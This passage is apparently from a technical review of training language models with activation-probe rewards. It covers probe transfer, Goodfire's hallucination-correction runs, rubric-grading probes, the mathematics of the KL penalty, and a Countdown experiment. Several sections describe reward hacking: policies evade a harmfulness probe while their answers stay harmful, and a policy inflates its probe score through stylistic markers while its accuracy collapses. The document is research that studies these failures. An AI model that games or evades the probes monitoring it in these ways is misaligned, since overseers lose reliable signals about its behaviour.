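Other measurements are scarce. Yeung and Ramaswamy report an AUROC of at least 0.95 when they transferred correctness probes between checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on arithmetic. That run rewarded correct answers, not the probe's score. In *Steering RL Training*, the accuracy of monitors for cheating on coding tasks fell by about 16 points during runs in which the policy learned to cheat and changed little in the others, but there were too few runs to establish the cause. Accuracy also depends on the threshold and on how common cheating is, so it can fall without the monitors' ranking getting worse.

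Pretraining changes a model far more than most reinforcement learning does. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early pretraining checkpoints to predict benchmark performance, then applied them to later checkpoints. One type of probe, fitted after 200,000 steps, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Another type's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56, close to chance. So how well a probe transfers depends on its design as well as on how much the model has changed.

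None of these experiments provides the most relevant measurement, which is the old probe's ranking, calibration, precision and recall on new, independently labeled rollouts from a policy trained on its own probe score.

### What a freshly trained probe shows

Researchers often check a trained policy by fitting a new probe to its activations. If the new probe does well on held-out examples, the property is still linearly decodable at that layer, so someone with labels can build a working detector for future monitoring. This result does not show that the old probe still works, or that its reward was valid during training.

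*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes one set of runs in which the researchers differentiated through a frozen harmfulness probe. The probe's loss fell to zero, but an independent measure of harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The average probe score had fallen for both harmful and benign completions, until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary and the probe stopped flagging them. A fresh linear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the trained Llama model, compared with 0.89 on the original, so its result alone would not have revealed the failure.

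Since both averages fell together, lowering the threshold might have restored detection. The result also depends on the training method. The loss here rewarded lower scores in absolute terms, so shifting every activation was enough to reduce it. In GRPO, an equal shift in the logits of all rollouts would have produced no advantage.

In other runs, the researchers updated the probe after each training step. By the end, its weight vector had turned by up to about 90°, while newly trained probes still had AUROCs of 0.87 on the Mistral model and 0.90 on the Llama model. This rotation doesn't prove that the original probe had become useless, because a model can encode a property along several directions. Tsatsos notes that two regularised probes can also have different weights even when the underlying directions agree. Running the original probe on the new activations tests directly whether it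 still works.

A fresh probe may also succeed by relying on particular words. In one example, a model trained against the harmfulness probe responded to a request about making a bomb by giving a harmless recipe, and the fresh probe still gave its highest scores to the token "bomb". Any language model encodes the words in its input, so a probe that relies on them can do well whatever has happened to the model's representation of harm. A classifier given only the text is a useful comparison. On XSTest, Tsatsos's best text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, well below his probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and one of the four probes reached only 0.669.

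A low probe score can also come from the choice of test set. Fresh honesty probes on Qwen3-14B reached an AUROC of 0.99 on data like their training data, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK. A probe on the original model had reached only 0.73 on MASK, so the low scores there reflect poor generalisation to that benchmark rather than damage from training the model.

When a fresh probe fails, the property may have become harder to decode, or there may be too few examples to fit a probe. Examples become scarcer as training succeeds, because the unwanted behaviour appears less often in new rollouts. *ActProbe* (2026) faced this shortage with a detector that predicts when a robot will fail. The researchers retrained the detector from scratch on recent attempts at every PPO step, and added a fixed set of 200 attempts from before reinforcement learning so that it always had enough failures to learn from.

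When this approach is applied to language models, a fresh probe can separate deceptive examples from honest ones by writing style if most of the deceptive examples come from the old policy and most of the honest ones from the new policy. Researchers can guard against this by training the probe on both kinds of example from each policy and computing the AUROC only on recent rollouts.

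## Probe rewards for factuality and rubric grading

Two experiments in 2026 used probes as the main reward for tasks that unit tests can't check. In February, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a model to correct its own false claims. In August, researchers at New York University and Yale trained one to write science answers that satisfy a grading rubric. Both teams had a stronger model label texts, fitted probes to the labels, and ran the probes on a frozen model while the policy trained.

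### Labels and probes for false claims

Prasad and colleagues call Goodfire's method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards. They used it to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to produce fewer hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims stated as fact. The prompts came from Longfact++, a collection of about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography.

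The original Gemma answered each question four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, then picked out every checkable claim and looked each one up on the web twice. The researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of about 5 million claims, Gemini found support for 65.5% and marked 22.9% as unsupported, while the rest remained undecided. An average answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported.

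Gemma then had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim in a short continuation, called an intervention. Gemini accepted 14.7% of the corrections, which have to supply the right fact, and 69.4% of the retractions, which only have to withdraw the right claim.

These labels trained four probes:

- The localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is unsupported.
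- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the claim without adding a new error.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right claim.

None of the four is linear. The localisation probe is a small transformer with four layers, and the others are attention probes. Each head of an attention probe computes

Σ aₜ vₜ,

where vₜ is a linear function of the normalised activation at token t and the weights aₜ add up to 1. A final linear layer turns the outputs of all the heads into scores. With fixed weights, this would be close to a linear probe on an average activation, but here the weights depend on the activations. All four probes read layer 20 of Gemma's 48 layers, and two of them also read layer 30.

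### The reward and the training run

At each step, the policy answered a batch of questions and the frozen original model processed the answers. The first two probes flagged claims whose estimated probability of being unsupported was at least 0.7. The policy then wrote 32 interventions for each flagged claim in a separate context, and the correction and retraction probes scored these interventions from the original model's activations. One update used 1,024 flagged claims, for a total of 32,768 interventions.

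The ratings of legibility and relevance that multiplied the probe's score were yes or no, so in practice they acted as a gate:

- An illegible or badly formatted intervention earned −0.2.
- An intervention earned 0 if it was vague, mentioned the correction exercise, or did something other than the action it had declared.
- Any other correction earned the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. A stricter test of specificity lowered the upper limit to 0.65 for corrections that failed it.
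- Any other retraction earned 0.65 times the probe's score minus a penalty m, with the difference limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.

The penalty m stopped the policy from retracting everything. It started at 0 and changed at each step by 0.2(q − 0.4), where q is the share of retractions among the valid interventions. If 70% were retractions, m rose by 0.06. At m = 0.3, the reward for a retraction with a probe score of 0.9 was 0.65 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.39, compared with 0.585 without the penalty.

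The policy learned to retract claims before it learned to fix them. Over three training runs, the untrained model fixed 4% of correctly flagged claims and properly retracted 13%. By step 60, the policy fixed only 3% and retracted 50%. By step 360, the end of training, it fixed 17% and retracted 36%. The combined success rate was about the same at both steps. Over the last 300 steps, the policy replaced some retractions with corrections, and its original answers also became more accurate.

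Prasad and colleagues trained with CISPO, a relative of GRPO that caps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, here at 4. They subtracted each group's mean reward but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a group with nearly equal scores produced only a small update. They also used a KL penalty but replaced its reference model with the current policy every 192 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measured divergence from the original Gemma, although the probes still read the original's activations.

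### What makes up the 58%

On 999 held-out questions, the complete system reduced unsupported claims by 58%. In this system, the probes scan each answer as the policy writes it. When they flag a claim, the policy writes 32 interventions, a majority vote decides between the possible actions, and the intervention with the highest probe score for that action goes into the answer. The policy then continues writing. The averages over three training runs show where the reduction came from:

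| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy without interventions | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy with interventions placed in the answer | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the claims that interventions resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The policy's own answers improved by 10 points even though the reward applied only to interventions. The answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so the policy did not improve by saying less. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, so the training did not obviously reduce completeness or clarity.

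The 35 points came from the effect of an intervention on the text after it. Once an answer contains a correction, the policy no longer builds on the error and may write more cautiously. Much of this effect occurs without training. In a summary for Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues report that inserting interventions into the original Gemma's answers reduced later errors by 24.9%. Counting the claims that the interventions resolved, the untrained model's total reduction with the same probes was about 31%. The trained policy reached about 57% with one intervention per claim instead of 32, so training added roughly 25 points. Goodfire's front page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, credits the whole 58% reduction to using interpretability to guide training.

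The last 13 points are a net figure. Interventions resolved about 3.1 unsupported claims per answer but also changed or withdrew about 0.9 supported ones that the probes had flagged by mistake. When the probes wrongly flagged a claim, the original Gemma kept the claim in 29% to 44% of cases, depending on the run, while the trained policy almost never did. This is probably because the training rewarded corrections and retractions but not keeping a flagged claim. Since most flags were right, always correcting or retracting flagged claims was a good strategy for earning reward.

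In about 3% of answers, an intervention disrupted the rest of the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy began with a valid correction. Later in the answer, it wrote that it had no knowledge of the case, then repeatedly discussed the case and retracted what it had written.

### Alternatives and cost

Imitation was less effective than reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the data used for the correction and retraction probes. The number of training steps is consistent with training only on the interventions that Gemini had accepted. The fine-tuned model reduced unsupported claims by 39.4% when interventions were placed in its answers, but its answers without interventions did not improve. This comparison used one training run.

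Selecting interventions by probe score also worked better than selecting them by Gemma's written judgements. A single intervention from the untrained model resolved 17% of correctly flagged claims. Choosing the best of 256 by probe score raised this to 34%, while choosing by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10 raised it to only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on such ratings hallucinated more than before. The researchers did not repeat that run with the final method.

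Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, which cost $3,818 at $2.40 per GPU-hour. Using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, at 3.5 cents for each of 9.8 million interventions. The claim that the probes were 90 times cheaper comes from this comparison. The Gemini estimate includes only search fees, so it is probably too low.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten takes about a million requests, and Gemini also graded about 660,000 interventions. At 3.5 cents each, these would cost roughly $58,000. Including this cost would reduce the saving for a single training run to between fivefold and sixfold, although later runs could reuse the probes. No one trained a policy on Gemini's rewards, and such a policy might have needed fewer steps. The website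 summary puts the cost for the probes at about $2,500 for the whole run of 360 steps, and does not explain why this is lower than the reward cost in the paper.

### Side effects and the grader

Prasad and colleagues compared the two models on ten standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original Gemma | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| PIQA | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 72.5 | 72.9 |
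| ARC-Easy | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| WinoGrande | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| MMLU | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 26.3 | 27.3 |

Most of the differences are negligible. For example, the gain on GPQA Diamond is two questions out of 198. The exception is a drop of 2.0 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a drop this large is unlikely to be chance, and the training was meant to help factual knowledge. Goodfire's claim of no degradation is therefore slightly too strong. The mathematics scores are weak evidence either way. Google reports a higher MATH score, 83.8, for the same model, so the test software probably failed to recognise many correct answers.

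A more serious limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the probes' labels and graded the final results. If it tends to accept one kind of false correction, the probes learn to reward that kind and the evaluation counts it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, using their own web searches, but did not publish an agreement rate. Another grader with independent sources would make the 58% figure more convincing.

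### Reading the probes on the trained policy

During training, the reward probes read only the original model's activations. If they also worked on the trained policy's activations, developers would not have to run both models after training. To test this, Prasad and colleagues had the policy write 32 interventions for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them, reading either the policy or the original model. They describe the comparison as using one training run, but their full results include three. In those runs, the chosen interventions resolved 54.6%, 55.3% and 56.0% of correctly flagged claims when the probes read the policy, and 55.3%, 55.1% and 56.1% when they read the original model.

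The choice of reader made almost no difference, but this test could not have shown a large loss. A single intervention from the trained policy already succeeded 52% of the time, and the full selection procedure, which included a majority vote that did not use the probes, raised this only to about 55%. Even probes that ranked the interventions at random would probably have lowered the success rate by only a few points. The share of claims that the policy fixed outright is more informative because selection raised it further, from 17% to 23%, and the two readers' results were still within half a point of each other. The test also compares only interventions for the same claim, so it measures how the probes rank them and would not detect a uniform shift in the scores.

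In the website summary, Prasad and colleagues conclude that the policy could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations. The experiment doesn't support this comparison, because the reader was frozen and training therefore did not reward the policy for changing its representations. The policy also changed little overall. Its average KL divergence from the original model was between 0.01 and 0.02 per token, which makes the successful transfer less surprising.

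The policy could still have evaded the probes through its text, by learning to write interventions that they overrated. The evidence against this is better, because Gemini's grades rose along with the reward. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could change with further optimisation.

The probes that flag claims, which did not supply the reward, also had to work on the trained policy. In validation, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94. On the trained policy's answers with interventions in place, the flags had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. These figures do not show that training damaged the probe, because two conditions changed at once. The probe now read the policy's activations instead of the original model's, and it scored passages marked by the localisation probe instead of by Gemini. If the localisation probe misses a claim, recall falls even if the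 classification probe would have caught it. The measures also differ, since AUROC covers every threshold while the precision and recall apply only at 0.7.

The full results allow a fairer comparison because they include the original model with the same pair of probes and the same threshold. Without interventions in the text, the probes caught 62% of unsupported claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's. With interventions, the figures were 62% and 56%. Most of the misses therefore come from a weakness the probes had before training. The probes do not scan the interventions, so they can't catch a false claim inside one, which may explain part of the further drop to 56%.

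All these results come from one company, one model and one collection of questions. Goodfire has since released Silico, which the company's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes as a platform with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives its price as $1,000 a month. A search found no reproduction of the hallucination result on Silico.

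### Small models as rubric judges

Xie and colleagues tested whether a simpler probe, a linear one on a small frozen model, could replace a large judge for rubric grading. A typical rubric has seven or eight criteria, and grading every answer against them takes a large judge a lot of computation.

Their main dataset contains 1,500 science questions, each with a reference answer and an answer from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each answer met each criterion. On 300 held-out questions, the linear probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.835. Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts and 0.449 when the researchers compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". A probe trained on labels for 100 questions reached 0.805.

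The model's written verdicts were far too lenient. They wrongly marked a criterion as met in 33.7% of all decisions, compared with 6.7% for the probe. For a question about how stars release energy, one criterion required the answer to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The answer named the fusion of hydrogen into helium but didn't mention this conversion. The written verdict marked the criterion as met, while the probe and GPT-4o marked it as unmet.

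The probe's advantage was smaller in larger models and on easier material. Xie and colleagues also built a general dataset of 1,042 questions with six criteria each, and measured accuracy weighted by each criterion's importance. The 1.7B model scored 0.518 with written verdicts and 0.875 with a probe, while the 8B model scored 0.888 and 0.914. Fine-tuning the 1.7B model to write verdicts raised its accuracy to 0.902, higher than with the probe.

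The science probe was less accurate on answers from unfamiliar models. Its macro-F1 fell to 0.741 when the test also included answers from Mistral and OLMo models. It was trained only on reference answers and Qwen3-4B answers, so it may partly have learned to tell these two styles apart. This drop matters when the probe is used as a reward, because a policy's writing changes during training.

### The rubric probes inside the training loop

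For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fitted separate probes to 500 labelled answers, which cost about $2.43 in GPT-4o fees. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, using four rollouts per question and changing only the judge between runs. After 800 updates, GPT-4o scored each policy's answers to 100 held-out questions. The table also gives each judge's macro-F1 in the earlier test on fixed answers.

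| Judge that supplied the reward | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Policy's final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | 0.232 (0.170–0.301) |
| Probe on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 (0.490–0.631) |
| Probe on Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 (0.573–0.708) |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 (0.514–0.659) |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 (0.432–0.575) |
| Written verdicts of Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.594 (0.523–0.662) |

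All the judges improved the policy substantially, but their ranking is much less certain. Xie and colleagues emphasise that the 1.7B probe beat the written verdicts of the 8B model, but their intervals overlap widely. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Each judge had one training run, and a second run could change the order.

As in Goodfire's experiment, one model supplied both the labels and the final scores. Xie and colleagues therefore compared answers from the untrained policy and the policy trained on the 1.7B probe themselves, without knowing which policy had written which answer. They preferred the trained policy in 72 of 100 pairs and the untrained one in 6. This confirms that the answers improved, although the annotators were members of the research team and the untrained policy was easy to beat, since it was a base model without instruction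 tuning. The researchers did not compare the probe-trained policy by hand with the one trained on written verdicts, so only GPT-4o's scores support the claim that the probe was the better judge.

Outside the rubric format, accuracy on the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, or about ten more correct answers.

Judging took 2.33 hours with the probe and 24.98 hours with written verdicts. Total training time fell only from about 11 hours and 12 minutes to 8 hours and 52 minutes, because the judge's calls ran in parallel and the policy still had to generate text and update its weights. The comparison also combines the savings from using a smaller model and from not generating verdicts.

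The saturated 8B probe produced the worst of the five policies and greatly overrated it. Near the end of training, the probe's average reward on a sample of 32 rollouts was 1.000, while GPT-4o scored the same policy 0.506 on the reserved questions. The corresponding figures were 0.911 and 0.643 for the 1.7B probe, and 0.706 and 0.594 for the written verdicts. These gaps are only approximate because the two measurements used different questions. Still, one answer from the policy trained on the 8B probe contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o scored it 0.

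The small training set may have contributed to the saturation. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, but the 500 labelled answers provided only 3,766 labels. A linear probe with more weights than training labels can usually fit those labels perfectly, which tends to push its probabilities towards 0 or 1. The 1.7B model's activations have 2,048 entries, fewer than the number of labels. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation. They concluded that developers should choose a judge by the quality of the policy it trains, because accuracy on fixed answers had not predicted that quality.

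## How optimisation separates the score from the truth

Xie and colleagues trained a policy on their saturated 8B probe, and the probe scored it far higher than GPT-4o did. A gap like this can open even if the probe never changes. The probe overrates some responses, and if these are rare enough, they barely affect its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Training the policy can then make them common.

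### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let R(y) = r(y) + λs(y) be the total reward for response y. With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises

E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

If the score depends only on the text, the policy with the highest possible value is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) + λs(y))/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

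Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Substituting π* into the KL divergence shows that, for any policy π,

E_π[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximiser. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight, whether or not it is correct.

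For two responses a and b, Z cancels and the odds are

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

Suppose response a is flawed and response b is sound, and the reference model writes a once for every 10,000 times it writes b. Both receive the same task reward, but the probe wrongly scores response a 1 point higher than response b. With λ = 0.5, the flawed response receives 0.5 more total reward.

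| β | Factor exp(0.5/β) | Odds of flawed to sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 | 1 to 67 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 0.04 | 268,337 | 27 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10^217 | about 10^213 to 1 |

Halving the penalty coefficient β squares the factor, so a small reduction in β can take the flawed response from rare to dominant. The flawed response has even odds at β ≈ 0.054, and *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. An error of 1 is the largest possible for a probability but ordinary for a logit.

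If the task reward penalises the flaw by 1 point, the flawed response earns 0.5 less in total, and at β = 0.1 its odds fall to about 1 in 1.5 million. The danger comes from flaws that the task reward does not penalise, and detecting these is usually the reason for adding an internal score.

A low KL divergence in the training log is little reassurance. A policy that always chose the flawed response over the sound one would have a divergence of only about 9.2 nats (log 10,000) for the whole response, or about 0.03 nats per token over 300 tokens.

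The formula also shows how an internal score affects responses that are all correct. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probability as in the reference model. A verifier that gives every correct answer a reward of 1 therefore leaves the correct answers in their original proportions. Adding an internal score breaks these ties. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.001, a score difference of 0.01 between two correct answers multiplies their relative odds by 148, although the difference may be only noise in the probe. GX-Chen and colleagues note that at this β the optimum is effectively a single solution.

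In practice, training stops well short of π* because it lasts for a limited number of steps, reinforces only responses that the policy samples, and uses a network that may be unable to represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that, when rewards are binary and the network can't match the optimum, a small β pushes the network towards ever fewer outputs, so falling short of π* does not necessarily make the outputs more varied.

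The formula assumes a fixed score, but under policy scoring the score changes with every update, and under snapshot scoring it changes at every refresh. The optimum moves each time, so the table no longer gives the endpoint.

Replacing the reference model in the KL penalty also changes where the policy ends up, even with a fixed score. If the policy reaches the optimum and developers then make it the new reference, the next round multiplies the odds by the same factor again. Two rounds at β = 0.1 give the same odds as one at β = 0.05. Prasad and colleagues replaced their reference every 192 steps, so their penalty limited how fast the policy moved but not how far it could eventually move.

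### Overoptimisation

The first systematic measurements of overoptimisation used conventional reward models. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained proxy reward models on the preferences of a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then stalled or fell as optimisation continued. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recounts a related finding that a KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the true reward. This suggests that the penalty acts mainly as early stopping.

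How far a policy can safely go depends on how many labels the scorer learned from. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. If K is much larger than log M, further optimisation brings no further true gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%.

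To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then used each proxy to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxies, the highest gold reward each achieved fitted √log M closely (R² = 0.992), but log M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990). They did not train a policy, and their proxies were whole language models, which can learn much more from extra data than a linear probe can. The result therefore gives no usable KL limit for a probe reward, though it does suggest that a probe fitted to a few thousand labels will not support much optimisation.

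An inaccurate score does not always cause this rise and fall. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a score that is too high by the same constant for every response. The constant cancels in the formula for π* and in GRPO's advantages. Harm comes from errors that favour some responses over others. Wahi notes that, depending on where those errors fall, more selection can steadily improve true quality, improve it and then reduce it, reduce it from the start, or reduce it and then improve it.

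### How a probe learns style

Writing style is a likely source of such errors because it often correlates with quality in the training data. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first, m, measures whether the arithmetic is right, and the second, t, measures whether the reasoning has a tidy, structured style. In the training data, m and t are always equal. A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only the arithmetic, while one with weights (0.5, 0.5) uses both. Both probes give the same logit on every such example, so held-out examples from the same collection cannot distinguish them. The usual penalty on large weights favours the second probe because its squared weights sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

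If the policy writes a response with wrong arithmetic and a very tidy style, so that m = −1 and t = 5, the first probe gives a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27, while the second gives a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a linear model of this kind, in which the learned reward is correct on one subspace of features and goes wrong only outside it. Reinforcement learning can move the policy's text outside that subspace because it rewards high scores wherever they occur.

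*Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes for concepts often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept. Other internal measures have the same weakness. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) strengthened the correlation between style and answers and found that most methods of detecting hallucinations became less accurate. The AUROC of one method, based on the probability the model assigns to the text, fell sharply from near 1.0.

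Some confounds matter more than others in a reward. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict the correctness of its answer. Across questions, adding the activations to the model's token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153, but the gain fell to about 0.05 when the baseline also included features of the question, so much of the signal was predictable from the question itself. Between right and wrong answers to the same question, the signal tracked how late the response stated its final answer, which was later in the correct response in 78% of 237 pairs.

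GRPO and RLOO largely remove the first confound, because all rollouts in a group answer the same question, but they don't remove the second. If a probe gives higher scores to responses that answer later, a policy can increase its reward just by delaying its answer.

### The Countdown experiment

The clearest test of a probe as a reward is a small student project from a Stanford course. In June 2026, Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on a number puzzle called Countdown. Each problem gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model must write an equation that reaches the target using each number exactly once. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. A program checks the answers, so they could compare the probe's scores with the truth throughout training.

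Yeung and Ramaswamy started with a version of the model that had already been trained on worked examples. They trained it for 100 RLOO steps with the checker as the reward, which raised its accuracy from 29% to 55%. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that the checker could parse, and 0 for anything else. They then fitted a logistic-regression probe to rollouts from the trained model. The probe used the layer-16 activation at the end of the reasoning, before the model wrote its answer, to predict whether that answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.98 on 406 new problems.

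Next, they trained two policies with the probe's probability as the only reward. One started from the model already trained with the checker, and the other from the earlier version. Both runs used RLOO for 100 steps with β = 0.001. The probe read a snapshot of the policy, which the software reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round. They also logged the checker's results.

| | Started from the checker-trained model | Started from the earlier model |
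|---|---|---|
| Average probe score | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.47 → 0.99 |
| Verified accuracy in the training log | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.17 |
| Accuracy of the first answer in a separate test | 55.0% → 23.6% | 29.0% → 7.3% |

The logged accuracy is probably the checker's average reward, which includes 0.1 for each wrong answer. In the second run, 7.3% of answers were correct, and counting 1 for each of those and 0.1 for each of the rest gives an average of 0.166, the final value in the log. The separate test is therefore the better measure of accuracy. It shows a loss of 31 percentage points in the first run, larger than the 25 that Yeung and Ramaswamy report as their main result.

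The second run failed faster than the first. In the first, the probe's score and the logged accuracy were still close at step 30, at 0.55 and 0.53, but by step 60 they were 0.95 and 0.39. In the second, the score had reached 0.86 by step 20, while the accuracy had fallen to 0.19. The probe was fitted to text from the checker-trained model, so the second policy's text and activations differed more from the probe's training data at the start.

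On fixed rollouts from the checker-trained model, the probe's average score estimated accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points, but it was no longer this precise after training against the probe.

### What the policies learned to write

After the second run, the policy's reasoning typically began with "Let me analyze this step by step". For the puzzle with 97, 11 and 46, it answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

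To measure this change, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven kinds of stylistic marker appeared in each of 8,000 rollouts per model. The markers included "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps and claims to have verified the answer. The checker-trained model used 2.00 kinds on average and the second run's final policy used 4.32. The share of rollouts with at least three kinds rose from 15% to 100%. The correlation between the count and correctness was 0.32 in the checker-trained model's rollouts and 0.03 in the final policy's.

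Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the probe had learned to rely partly on style and that the policy exploited this. This is plausible, but their analysis doesn't establish it. The second run started from the earlier model, not the checker-trained one, so part of the difference in style may have existed before the run. The fall in correlation is also weak evidence, because little variation remains to correlate when every rollout has at least three kinds of marker and only about 8% are correct.

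The markers also can't explain most of the probe's original accuracy. The marker count has a correlation of 0.32 with correctness, so it accounts for about 10% of the variation, far too little for an AUROC of 0.98. About 17% of the checker-trained model's correct rollouts reportedly had at least three kinds of marker, compared with 12.5% of the wrong ones. It is more likely that the probe mostly used other information and that the policy moved to a style that was rare in the probe's training data. A direct test would be to add the markers to wrong solutions without changing the arithmetic and measure how much the probe's score rises.

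The rise from 0.45 to 0.99 may also include a representation shift, because the snapshot changed during training.

Yeung and Ramaswamy report that the first policy wrote many answers in each rollout and the second only one. They describe these as opposite tricks, but the difference is probably a side effect of how they ran the later tests. The number of answers could not have affected the reward, because the probe read its activation before the first answer and, according to their appendix, the training software stopped every rollout after one answer.

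They suggest, but did not try, fitting the probe to correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same neutral style. Labelling recent rollouts would also provide well-written wrong answers for refitting the probe. The gain from refitting may be limited, though. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining conventional reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation but helps less each time.

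### Keeping the checker in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried two ways of using the probe alongside the checker and derived a third. Each trained policy started from the earlier model and trained for 100 steps, as did the policy trained on the checker alone.

The first method multiplied the checker's reward by the probe's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. The useful result is that accuracy did not collapse. It was 61.1% on the first answer, compared with 58.3% for the policy trained on the checker alone. This gain of 2.8 percentage points is significant if all 8,000 rollouts are treated as independent (p < 0.001), but not if only one rollout is used for each of the 500 problems (p ≈ 0.18). The second analysis is more credible because rollouts for the same problem resemble each other.

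That protection may depend on RLOO. If four wrong answers have probe scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. RLOO gives them advantages between −0.04 and 0.04. GRPO would divide by the standard deviation of the rewards and give advantages between −1.34 and 1.34, which produces a full-strength update towards whichever wrong answer the probe scores highest. A checker that gave wrong answers a reward of exactly 0 would prevent this.

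The second method used the probe to select rollouts. It sampled eight for each problem and kept the four with the highest probe scores. The other four received zero advantage, and the checker alone supplied the reward. This usefully concentrates training on the probe's mistakes, because a wrong rollout with a high probe score stays in the update and gets a negative advantage whenever other rollouts in the group are correct. Accuracy was 59.8%, a gain of 1.5 points that also disappears in the cautious analysis.

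Yeung and Ramaswamy consider the fall in the average number of answers per rollout, from 1.83 to 0.91, the more reliable result, and describe it as learning to commit early and get it right. But an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of rollouts contained no answer. Training also stopped every rollout after its first answer, so the selector could not have favoured rollouts with fewer answers.

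**The probe as a baseline.** The third method leaves the checker's reward unchanged and uses the probe only in RLOO's baseline:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average probe score of the other rollouts).

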